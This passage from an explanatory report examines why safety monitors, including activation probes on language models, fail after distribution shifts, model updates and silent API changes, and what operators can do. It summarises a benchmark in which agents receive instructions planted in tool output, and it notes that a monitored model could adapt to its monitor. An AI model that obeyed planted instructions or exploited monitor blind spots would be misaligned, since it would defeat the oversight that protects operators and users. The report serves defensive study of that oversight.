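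Oldfield and colleagues built a cascade without a second language model. Their classifier first computes a linear score from the model's internal states. If the result is uncertain, it adds terms based on products of two internal numbers, then of three, and stops once it is confident. On average it needed little more computation than a linear probe and performed about as well as the full classifier. The training and test prompts came from the same collection, so the results do not show how the method handles a shift. Like other cascades, it cannot correct a confident mistake in the first step, because the calculation ends there.

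### High AUC but few useful alarms

The probe in a cascade has to work at particular thresholds, and a good AUC does not guarantee that it will. Suppose 8% of harmless items score above every harmful item, and the other 92% score below every harmful item. The AUC is 0.92, but at any threshold that flags only 5% of harmless items, the monitor catches no harmful ones.

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, found a real case almost as bad. The study monitored agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as email. In one benchmark, AgentDojo, a tool returned text containing a planted instruction, and a probe had to predict whether the agent would obey it. The agent, based on Qwen2.5-7B, attempted each task ten times.

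One probe, which averaged internal states over the whole request, had an AUC of 0.92 for individual attempts. At a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the instruction at least once. The study's main probe, which read only the last token, caught two. At a threshold meant to allow 10% false alarms, the main probe caught 20, but its false alarm rate was 18.7%. When Gao combined this probe with information from the text, the false alarm rate was 20%.

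The extra false alarms are unlikely to be due to chance. If the tasks used to set the threshold had resembled the test tasks, a false alarm rate of 18.7% or more would have had a probability of about 0.2%. The model and the probe were the same, but the tasks had probably changed enough to make the threshold wrong.

Repeated checks add false alarms, just as running many drift tests does. If a probe has a 5% false positive rate and checks a harmless task ten times, it has about a 40% chance of raising at least one false alarm, assuming the checks are independent. An operator who moves a probe from single prompts to agents that take many steps can therefore get far more false alarms even if the individual scores don't change.

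The threshold also needs enough independent harmless examples. If an operator sets it at the highest of m harmless scores, the chance that more than 5% of future harmless items will exceed it is at most 0.95ᵐ. This limit is just under 5% with 59 examples and 31% with 23. Another of Gao's benchmarks had only 23 independent examples, too few to set any threshold under the study's rule. Checking the same task many times does not solve this, because the results are not independent.

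Probes showed some value on two other benchmarks, where monitors that combined internal states with text had AUCs of 0.96 and 0.93 and caught 64% and 72% of the relevant cases at the stricter setting. The AgentDojo result is less certain, because the study had planned for at least 40 cases to catch and got 38. The study also used one small model and one type of attack. It counted ten attempts as a single case, so an operator who runs each task once would get different rates.

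### When somebody updates the model

A probe learns what particular internal numbers mean in one version of a model. An update can change those numbers even when the model's answers hardly change. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then tested the same probes after twelve kinds of update.

Some updates quantized the model, which means storing its weights with less precision to make it cheaper to run. The others fine-tuned it, which means training it further. In LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning, the developer trains a small set of additional weights, leaves the original ones unchanged, and can later merge the two sets. QLoRA adds the new weights to a quantized model.

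Duan counted each combination of model, monitor, update, layer and training run as a test cell, 2,520 in all.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by at least 0.05 | AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 2% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43% | 14% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43% | 14% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

Quantization may have done so little harm because, unlike fine-tuning, it is meant to preserve what the model computes. Merging the weights made almost no difference, so the damage came from fine-tuning rather than from how the developer ran the model.

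Drops were also more common for some types of monitor than for others. Probes for personal information had a drop of at least 0.05 in 57% of cells, compared with 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for a probe that separated unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. Some of the fine-tuning taught the models to remove personal information from text, which may have changed the internal states that the probes for personal information used.

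A small fall in AUC could hide a larger loss of recall. For harmful requests, median AUC fell by 0.024, but median recall at a 1% false positive rate fell by 10 percentage points. For high-stakes situations, median AUC fell by 0.014 and median recall by 12 points.

The 2,520 cells share models, data and layers, so they are not independent tests. The study is also a single-author preprint, and its high-stakes examples were synthetic. Still, the contrast between quantization and fine-tuning is large and appeared in both models. It is less clear whether the percentages apply to much larger models or to the updates companies make in practice.

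### Repairing a probe without new labels

In most cases the updated model still contained the information the probe needed, but in a different combination of internal numbers. New probes that Duan trained on 42 of the affected cells recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance.

This lets an operator repair the probe without labels. Suppose a model has two internal numbers and the probe's score is the first one. Before an update, a harmful prompt gives (4, 1) and a harmless one gives (1, 1). Afterwards, the harmful prompt gives (1, 4) and the harmless one still gives (1, 1). The old probe now scores both prompts 1. But if the operator swaps the two numbers before applying the probe, the scores are 4 and 1 again.

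A real model has thousands of internal numbers, so the operator estimates the conversion from examples. The operator runs the same prompts through the old and new models, finds the linear map that best turns the new internal states into the old ones, and applies it to the new model's states before they reach the probe. The prompts don't have to be labeled as harmful or harmless, but the operator needs the old model or its stored internal states for those prompts.

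Duan tried this on 216 cells, and the method repaired all 111 that needed it. Privacy probes returned to an AUC of 0.85 to 0.86, compared with 0.855 before the update. Performance got much worse when Duan deliberately mismatched the prompts or used a random map, so the repairs depended on matching the two models.

A repair counted as a success if it recovered half of the lost AUC or brought the AUC above 0.70, which is not a very strict standard. The method also assumes that the new model keeps the relevant information, because no conversion could restore what training had removed. Because the test measured AUC, it did not show whether an operator could keep using the old threshold.

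### The old threshold after an update

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested both the probe and its threshold on 16 public updates of language models. They tested two of the updates with two sets of prompts, for a total of 18 main comparisons. In each comparison, they set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts on the old model, then applied the same probe and threshold to the new one.

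The false positive rate at least doubled in ten comparisons, fell to half or less in one, and changed by less than a factor of two in the other seven. The AUC never changed by more than 0.006. None of the 18 probes had become outdated by Duan's standards.

Replacing the base version of Mistral-7B with the instruction-tuned version caused the largest increase in the false positive rate, from 1% to 15%, and raised recall from 40% to 79%. The extra false alarms would make that failure easy to notice. Updating the instruction-tuned version from 0.1 to 0.2 reduced the false positive rate by about 95% and recall from 74% to 37%, but AUC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973.

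This could happen in the network example if an update lowered every score by 1. The ranking of attacks and harmless items would not change, so the AUC would stay at 0.98. But recall would fall from 75% to 37%, and the false positive rate from 1% to 0.04%. These figures are close to those for the Mistral update.

If 10 of 10,000 daily prompts were harmful, the Mistral update would reduce the number of alarms from about 107 a day to nine, and the number of correct alarms from seven to three or four. An operator would notice the change but could mistake it for an improvement, because a much larger share of the alarms would be correct.

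Shire and Kim propose a check that needs no new labels. The operator stores the harmless prompts used to set the threshold, runs them through the updated model, and calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of their new scores. If the scores are roughly normal, the new false positive rate at threshold T is about

1 − Φ((T − μ) / σ)

The check raises an alarm if this estimate has at least doubled or halved. In the first group of updates, which the researchers tested at many layers, it detected 92% of the cases where the real rate had changed that much and passed 90% of the others. A rule based on Duan's AUC limits detected only 2%. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on the same scores detected more cases than the new check, but passed only 54% of the harmless updates.

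Operators can use the same stored prompts to choose a new threshold. In all nine comparisons in the first group, this brought the false positive rate back to between 0.96% and 1.02%. Duan's repair did not reliably restore the rate. After Shire and Kim converted the new internal states to resemble the old ones, the AUC remained high, but the false positive rate at the old threshold was often still too high or too low by a factor of more than 1.5. With one way of estimating the conversion, this happened in every comparison. Operators who use the repair should therefore also check the threshold.

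Stored harmless prompts cannot reveal a loss of recall if an update lowers only the scores of harmful prompts. Detecting that loss still requires test cases with known answers. The new threshold can also be wrong if users' harmless prompts no longer resemble the stored ones.

A monitored model may also adapt to a monitor itself, and tests of ordinary updates would not necessarily reveal this.

### Unannounced changes behind an API

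These checks are useful only if the operator knows when to run them. Many operators reach a language model through an API, a service that accepts a prompt and returns the model's reply. They usually can't attach a probe, but they may use the model as a prompted monitor. Bajaj lists a silent update by the provider as a separate kind of failure. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) gives fine-tuning, quantization and edits to the standing instructions as examples of changes a provider might make.

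In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) looked for such changes in 189 services from ten providers. Every hour for more than four months, they sent each service the letter "x" and asked for one token in reply. The services also returned the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These vary slightly between requests, so the researchers compared each day's averages with the next day's and looked for unusually large differences.

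The researchers found 37 suspected changes in 29 services from seven providers, or nearly one change per service per year. All but three affected models with public weights, which users might expect to stay the same. They asked some providers about earlier cases. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, although one of those, Nebius AI, said it made changes regularly. No provider confirmed a particular change, so the count remains an estimate. The method detected no changes in OpenAI's 19 services.

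The test costs about 14 cents a year per service at the prices the study used. In experiments, it could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. It was less sensitive to LoRA, the type of update that caused many of the failures in Duan's study, although the LoRA changes in these experiments were very small. Only 23% of the services the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a large gateway to language models, returned the necessary probabilities. The test can't distinguish a change of model from a change of hardware, or show whether a monitor has become worse.

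A provider might also send only some requests to a different model, and no single reply would reveal the substitution. If a provider handled 10% of long prompts with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite instead of Flash, the error rates in the Google study imply that the share of missed attacks would rise from 6% to 11%.

*API-TAIL* (2026) presents a test that detects this kind of partial change from the returned text alone. With 200 requests, the test detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. Its false alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 services running the correct model. An audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges, and scoring the replies took a few minutes of computing. The operator needs a local copy of the expected model to score the replies, so the test does not suit monitors built on models with private weights.

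## What can operators do when a monitor may be out of date?

Operators can reset the monitor's threshold, retrain it, send doubtful items to people, add a second monitor, or limit what the monitored system may do. Each response suits only some kinds of shift. Retraining on recent data can make a monitor worse if the data contain an attack that nobody has noticed. EU law will require the providers of some monitors to keep collecting performance data, but it does not require them to check recall.

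### Resetting the threshold

A new threshold is enough to restore a monitor's performance when a change moves the scores of attacks and harmless items by the same amount. Suppose a software update raises every score in the network example by 1. If the operator resets the threshold using recent harmless items, the threshold moves from 2.33 to 3.33, the false positive rate returns to 1%, and recall returns to 75%.

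In *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models*, Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues (2026) describe a similar case in breast screening. After a software update to the X-ray equipment, an unchanged AI system flagged three times as many women for further tests. They conclude that an update like this requires a new threshold.

If only harmless scores have risen, the same reset restores the false positive rate but lowers recall to 37%, as the rolling threshold did. If only attack scores have fallen, the reset changes nothing. To tell these situations apart, the operator needs recent attacks or planted test cases.

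*Where Does Detection Fail?* (Shi, Xiang et al., 2026) tested threshold resets on recordings from SWaT, a water treatment plant built for security research. Five detectors had learned how the plant normally behaves. Each scored how far the plant departed from that behavior and raised an alarm when the score passed a threshold. The reset moved each threshold to the level that 1% of scores from the previous 12 hours had exceeded. Another version also refitted each detector's reference, its statistical description of normal errors, to recent data. In the table, recall is the share of moments during attacks when the detector raised an alarm, and the second figure in each cell is the false positive rate.

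| Detector | Original threshold | Threshold reset | Threshold and reference reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSIBF | 94%, 80% | 71%, 3% | 40%, 5% |
| FuSAGNet | 95%, 79% | 20%, 2% | 71%, 1% |
| GDN | 93%, 80% | 16%, 10% | 35%, 1% |
| TranAD | 93%, 78% | 1%, 2% | 7%, 2% |
| GeCo | 69%, 1% | 16%, 1% | 5%, 1% |

The first four detectors were useless at their original thresholds because they flagged about 80% of normal moments. A new threshold largely fixed NSIBF but left TranAD catching almost nothing. GeCo did not need a new threshold, since its false positive rate was still 1%, and it lost most of its recall when given one.

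Label shift is different. If attacks double from 10 to 20 a day but look the same, a lower threshold becomes worthwhile because each extra alarm is about twice as likely to be correct. If the threshold moved from 2.33 to 2.10, an item right at it would be as likely to be an attack as an item at the old threshold was before the increase. Recall would rise to 82%, and false alarms to about 180 a day.

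### Reweighting old data

Operators can deal with covariate shift by reweighting old labelled data, as in the example of Dutch and German users. Each old item gets the weight

w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x)

which is how much more common that kind of item has become.

Suppose a bank's monitor catches 70% of online frauds and 90% of frauds in shops. The reference data contain 50 frauds of each kind per 100,000 payments, so recall is 80%. Online purchases then rise from 30% to 60% of all payments. To match the new mix, the bank weights each online payment in the reference data by 0.6/0.3 = 2 and each shop payment by 0.4/0.7 = 0.57. The reweighted data contain 100 online frauds and about 29 shop frauds, so recall on them is 74%. The bank can calculate this before customers report any new frauds, and it can use the same weights to retrain the monitor or choose another threshold.

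Large weights make the results less reliable, because a few old items stand for many new ones. A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw². In this example, 10,000 old payments have an effective sample size of about 7,000. If only 1% of the old payments had been online, it would be about 280. If none had been online, no weight could make up for the missing examples. Reweighting also fails if fraudsters change their methods.

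### Adaptive conformal inference

In 2021, Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts a threshold after every item instead of resetting it occasionally. They designed it for models that predict a set or range of answers, to control how often the prediction leaves out the true answer. Operators can use it to control how often a monitor raises false alarms.

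Let α be the false positive rate the operator wants. When harmless item t arrives, the threshold is the score that a share α_t of the reference items exceed. The method then updates that share:

α_(t+1) = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

Here err_t is 1 if the item raised a false alarm and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the step size. With α = 0.01 and γ = 0.005, a false alarm lowers α_t by 0.00495, which raises the threshold. Each harmless item that raises no alarm increases α_t by 0.00005. It takes 99 such increases to offset the decrease from one false alarm, so the steps balance when 1% of harmless items raise an alarm.

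The long-run guarantee comes from adding up the steps. Over T items, α_t changes in total by γ × (αT − number of false alarms). This total cannot grow without limit. Once α_t falls below 0 the monitor raises no alarms and α_t has to rise, and once it exceeds 1 the monitor flags everything and α_t has to fall. It follows that

|false positive rate over T items − α| ≤ (max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ) / (γT)

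In the network example, the false positive rate would be within 2 percentage points of the target after one day and within 0.2 after ten. This holds for any sequence of items, even one that an attacker has chosen. The method also takes little extra work, because investigators already find out which alarms are false, and nearly all the other items are harmless.

The guarantee covers only the average rate of the error that the method counts. A monitor that flagged 100 harmless items in a row and then flagged none of the next 9,900 would meet the 1% target exactly but miss almost every attack. If attackers change tactics while harmless traffic stays the same, α_t hardly changes and recall still falls to 9%.

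An operator could apply the same rule to missed attacks instead, with a target of 25% and γ = 0.05. The average miss rate would be certain to come within 5 points of the target only after 320 attacks, or about a month at ten a day. The operator would also have to find out about every attack the monitor missed, and that information is usually lacking.

### Retraining on a schedule or on a trigger

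Operators can retrain a monitor to handle concept drift and new kinds of attack if they have labelled examples of them. *Context-Aware Web Attack Detection in Open-Source SIEM Systems* (2026) simulated this with a detector trained on three types of web attack. Its F1 score fell from 0.905 to 0.465 when three new types appeared. After retraining on the old and new data together, it scored 0.811 on a later test, 0.215 more than the original model. Keeping the old data matters because a model updated on new cases can get worse at old ones. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, warn that a medical model may lose its ability to recognise rare conditions in this way.

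Operators can retrain at fixed intervals or wait for a sign of trouble. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared the two in simulations that allowed each policy at most five, ten or 20 retrainings over 10,000 items. The relation between inputs and answers changed halfway through. The table gives accuracy after the change for a model that stayed fixed between retrainings.

| When the model was retrained | Abrupt change | Gradual change | Recurring change |
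|---|---|---|---|
| On a fixed schedule | 70% | 71% | 56% |
| When recent errors passed a limit | 62% | 61% | 60% |
| When ADWIN detected a change in errors | 61% | 55% | 58% |
| Never | 49% | 50% | 53% |

The schedule did better after abrupt and gradual changes. It did worse than the error limit under recurring changes, but the difference was not statistically significant. On data from a real network, with an abrupt change added, the schedule reached 88% accuracy, compared with 78% for the error limit and 62% for ADWIN, though the test used only three versions of the data.

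The triggers failed because they made poor use of their limited retrainings. The error limit reacted to noise and used about two-thirds to three-quarters of them before anything had changed. ADWIN was too conservative and, under gradual change, used only 30% of its allowed retrainings. A schedule can also miss retrainings if training is slow. In one setting, a new model took 520 steps to train and deploy but retraining was scheduled every 500 steps, so the system skipped every other retraining.

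These results may not carry over to monitors for rare events. Dasari measured accuracy rather than recall, and assumed that the correct answer arrived immediately after each prediction. While choosing datasets, he tried ADWIN on card fraud data, where frauds are 3.5% of transactions. ADWIN used its whole allowance on false triggers in 51 of 54 settings.

*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) gives each retraining a penalty, measured in wrong predictions, instead of limiting the number of retrainings, and delays labels by 800 items. It uses 13 data streams, most of them derived from the same few datasets. When the penalty was at most one wrong prediction, a fixed schedule did best on seven streams, and an ADWIN trigger did best or tied for best on the other six. On a long stream of insect sensor readings with recurring changes, the schedule was right 54%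 of the time, the trigger 49%, and a model that was never updated 17%. This is the opposite of the order in Dasari's recurring case. When the penalty was 200 wrong predictions, the policies no longer differed significantly.

The choice therefore depends on the data and on the cost of retraining relative to the cost of mistakes. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) also includes this ratio in its tests. A schedule has one clear advantage for a monitor: retraining happens even if nobody notices the failure. An error trigger may never fire if the operator checks only alarms. But neither approach can train the monitor on missed attacks unless someone has found and labelled some of them.

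### When retraining teaches the monitor that a fault is normal

Many detectors learn only from normal data, and their operators often assume that recent data are normal. If an attack is under way, the detector may learn to accept it.

This happened to GeCo in the experiment at the water plant. The recording includes a ten-hour attack. Each refit used a 12-hour window that ended an hour before the refit, so by the end of the attack, nine of the 12 hours in the window came from the attack. GeCo's recall fell from 69% to 5%, but its false positive rate stayed at about 1%, so an operator who watched only false alarms would not have noticed the problem.

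The refits already included a safeguard. If more than 20% of the scores in the last hour were unusually high, the system skipped the next refit, and it could keep skipping refits for up to 24 hours in a row. This helped FuSAGNet, whose AUC was 0.92 with the safeguard and 0.71 without it. GeCo's AUC was 0.52 either way. The safeguard depends on the detector's own scores, so it can't help once the attack's scores look ordinary.

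Updating a monitor less often may be safer. Shi and colleagues studied 15 combinations of detector and dataset, and updating lowered the AUC in all eight where the old reference still fitted the data. The average AUC was 0.75 with no updates, 0.76 with updates everywhere and 0.81 with updates only where the old reference no longer fitted. But they judged the fit from the whole recording, which an operator could not do in real time.

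*Self-adaptive web intrusion detection system* (2009) describes a detector that updated itself more than 205,000 times, nearly always by adding a normal request to its model of normal traffic. Its detection rate slowly fell, but stayed constant when the researchers switched the updates off. The overall performance score hardly changed because attacks were rare. The paper attributes the decline to overfitting to normal requests rather than to hidden attacks. *IMPACT* (2026) reports that detectors that treat unlabelled training data as normal miss more of the later anomalies that resemble those hidden in the training data.

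Operators can also use duration to tell a fault from a change in conditions. *Fault detection in propulsion motors in the presence of concept drift* (Tveten and Stakkeland, 2024) studies monitors that compare the temperature of a ship's motor with a prediction. After maintenance changed the cooling, one motor ran about 7 degrees below its prediction. If the alarm went off at 10 degrees above the prediction, the motor would now have to heat up by 17 degrees to trigger it. The paper's method adds a correction to the prediction instead of retraining the model. It treats a difference as a change in conditions only if the difference lasts more than a day, because the faults it is meant to detect develop within hours. The method would probably mistake a cooling system that clogged up over several weeks for a change in conditions.

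Operators can also keep the old model and return to it if the new one does worse. Sadeghian and colleagues tested a policy that tried each new model on part of the stream before using it on all of it. On a stream with subtly corrupted data, the policy went back to the old model about nine times per run, but only 56% of its predictions were right, compared with 60% for scheduled retraining and 61% for triggered retraining. Across the streams, the trial often rejected new models that would have done better than the old ones. A trial also needs correct labels, because if reviewers have labelled an ongoing attack as harmless, a model that has learned to accept it will look like the better one.

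### Passing uncertain cases to people

A monitor can abstain, leaving the decision to a person when its score is neither clearly high nor clearly low. In the network example, the operator might send investigators every item that scores between 1.33 and 2.33, in addition to the alarms. This would add about 820 items a day, or 68 hours of work at 12 an hour. These items would include two of the ten daily attacks, which would raise recall from 75% to 95% if the investigators recognised them.

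After the attackers change their method, the same range contains almost three attacks a day, and abstention raises recall from 9% to 37%. Abstention therefore helps with any shift that moves attacks into the uncertain range. It doesn't help with the six or so attacks a day that score below that range, unless an out-of-distribution detector flags them. Like airport screeners, investigators may also overlook attacks because attacks are so rare. But their findings provide labels for items that raised no alarm, and the operator can use those labels in retraining.

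### Adding a second monitor

A second monitor helps most when it misses different attacks from the first. Suppose each of two monitors catches 75% of attacks, and the operator investigates an alarm from either. If their misses are independent, 0.25 × 0.25 = 6.25% of attacks get past both, so together they catch about 94%.

Now suppose a share s of attacks is invisible to both, for example because neither monitor receives the data in which those attacks would show up. If m is the share that each monitor misses, and their misses among the remaining attacks are independent, then

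share missed by both = s + (m − s)² / (1 − s)

| Attacks invisible to both | Recall of each monitor | Combined recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 94% |
| 10% | 75% | 88% |
| 20% | 75% | 80% |
| 25% | 75% | 75% |

The second monitor also adds false alarms. If each monitor has a false positive rate of 1% and their false alarms are independent, investigators get about 200 a day instead of 100. The operator could instead lower the first monitor's threshold until it alone produced that many false alarms, which would raise its recall on the old attacks to 83%. That is better than adding a second monitor with a shared blind spot of 20%.

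When attackers adopt the new method, the lower threshold gives a recall of only about 15%. A second monitor of the same design would also catch 9% of the new attacks, so the pair would catch at most 18%. A monitor that used other evidence, such as records from the computers themselves instead of network traffic, might still catch 75%, and the pair would then catch about 77%.

Operators can also use two monitors to estimate how many attacks both miss. If each monitor catches 750 attacks, 563 of these are the same, and the monitors catch attacks independently, the estimated total is 750 × 750 / 563, or about 1,000. However, the estimate leaves out any attacks that neither monitor can detect. If there were 200 such attacks among 1,000, and each monitor independently caught 750 of the other 800, both would catch about 703 of the same attacks and the estimated total would be only 800.

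### Restricting the system until the monitor passes new tests

Operators who don't know what has changed can still limit the harm from missed cases. A bank could phone customers before it releases large payments. A company that updates a language model could keep the old version in service until its probes pass tests on the new one, or refuse prompts longer than any used to test its monitor. Limiting harm can help under every form of shift because it doesn't depend on a correct diagnosis.

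Operators can instead suspend the monitor, but this is riskier. *Real-time and adaptive anomaly detection algorithm for cyclostationary models* (2026) recommends that a detector stop making decisions after operating conditions change and resume once it has retrained on the new normal data. This avoids many false alarms, but real faults can go undetected in the meantime, and someone has to check that the new data contain none.

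Restrictions delay users and reduce the service they get, so operators face pressure to lift them early. Restrictions also start only when somebody suspects a problem, and a silent failure gives nobody a reason to suspect one. To avoid relying on suspicion, operators can tie restrictions to events they can see, such as a model update or a new type of sensor. The tests for lifting restrictions have to include cases from the new conditions.

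### What the law and regulators require

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a plan for monitoring them once they are in use. Providers must "actively and systematically" collect, document and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime to evaluate whether it still meets the Act's requirements. These include an appropriate level of accuracy, and providers must state their accuracy measures in the instructions for use.

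These duties do not apply yet. The 2026 Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review (2026) reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The earlier date is for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and the later one is for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Rotalinti and colleagues expect medical AI to count as high-risk. The bank's monitor probably would not, because the Act exempts fraud detection from its entry on credit scoring. The network monitor probably would not either, because the Act does not treat tools used only for cybersecurity as safety components.

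Article 72 requires more than storing data, but it does not mention recall or require anyone to check items that raised no alarm. A provider that declared recall as its accuracy measure would have good reason to keep measuring it. Alarms and complaints alone are arguably not enough to evaluate accuracy, but the Article does not settle this.

In 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Health Canada and Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency published ten principles for machine learning in medical devices, which include monitoring deployed models and managing the risks of retraining. The FDA has since promoted predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make to a model, how it will validate them, and how it will reverse an update that makes performance worse. These plans are optional in the United States and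 mainly govern changes to a model, not how often anyone must measure its recall.

Rotalinti and colleagues report the views of an expert group that the MHRA hosted. The group gives manufacturers the main responsibility for monitoring, while regulators use audits and reporting duties to check that suitable monitoring is in place. It advises manufacturers to set limits in advance for when drift requires a warning or action, and notes that a loss of sensitivity, the medical term for recall, may be an immediate safety concern. It suggests measures such as suspending a system that diagnoses patients if the drift is sudden and large, while planned recalibration may be enough if the drift is slow and small.

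This expert advice is not binding and sets no minimum number of cases to check. The group also lists reliable drift detection with few or late labels as an unsolved research problem, so a manufacturer following the advice would still have to decide how to measure sensitivity.
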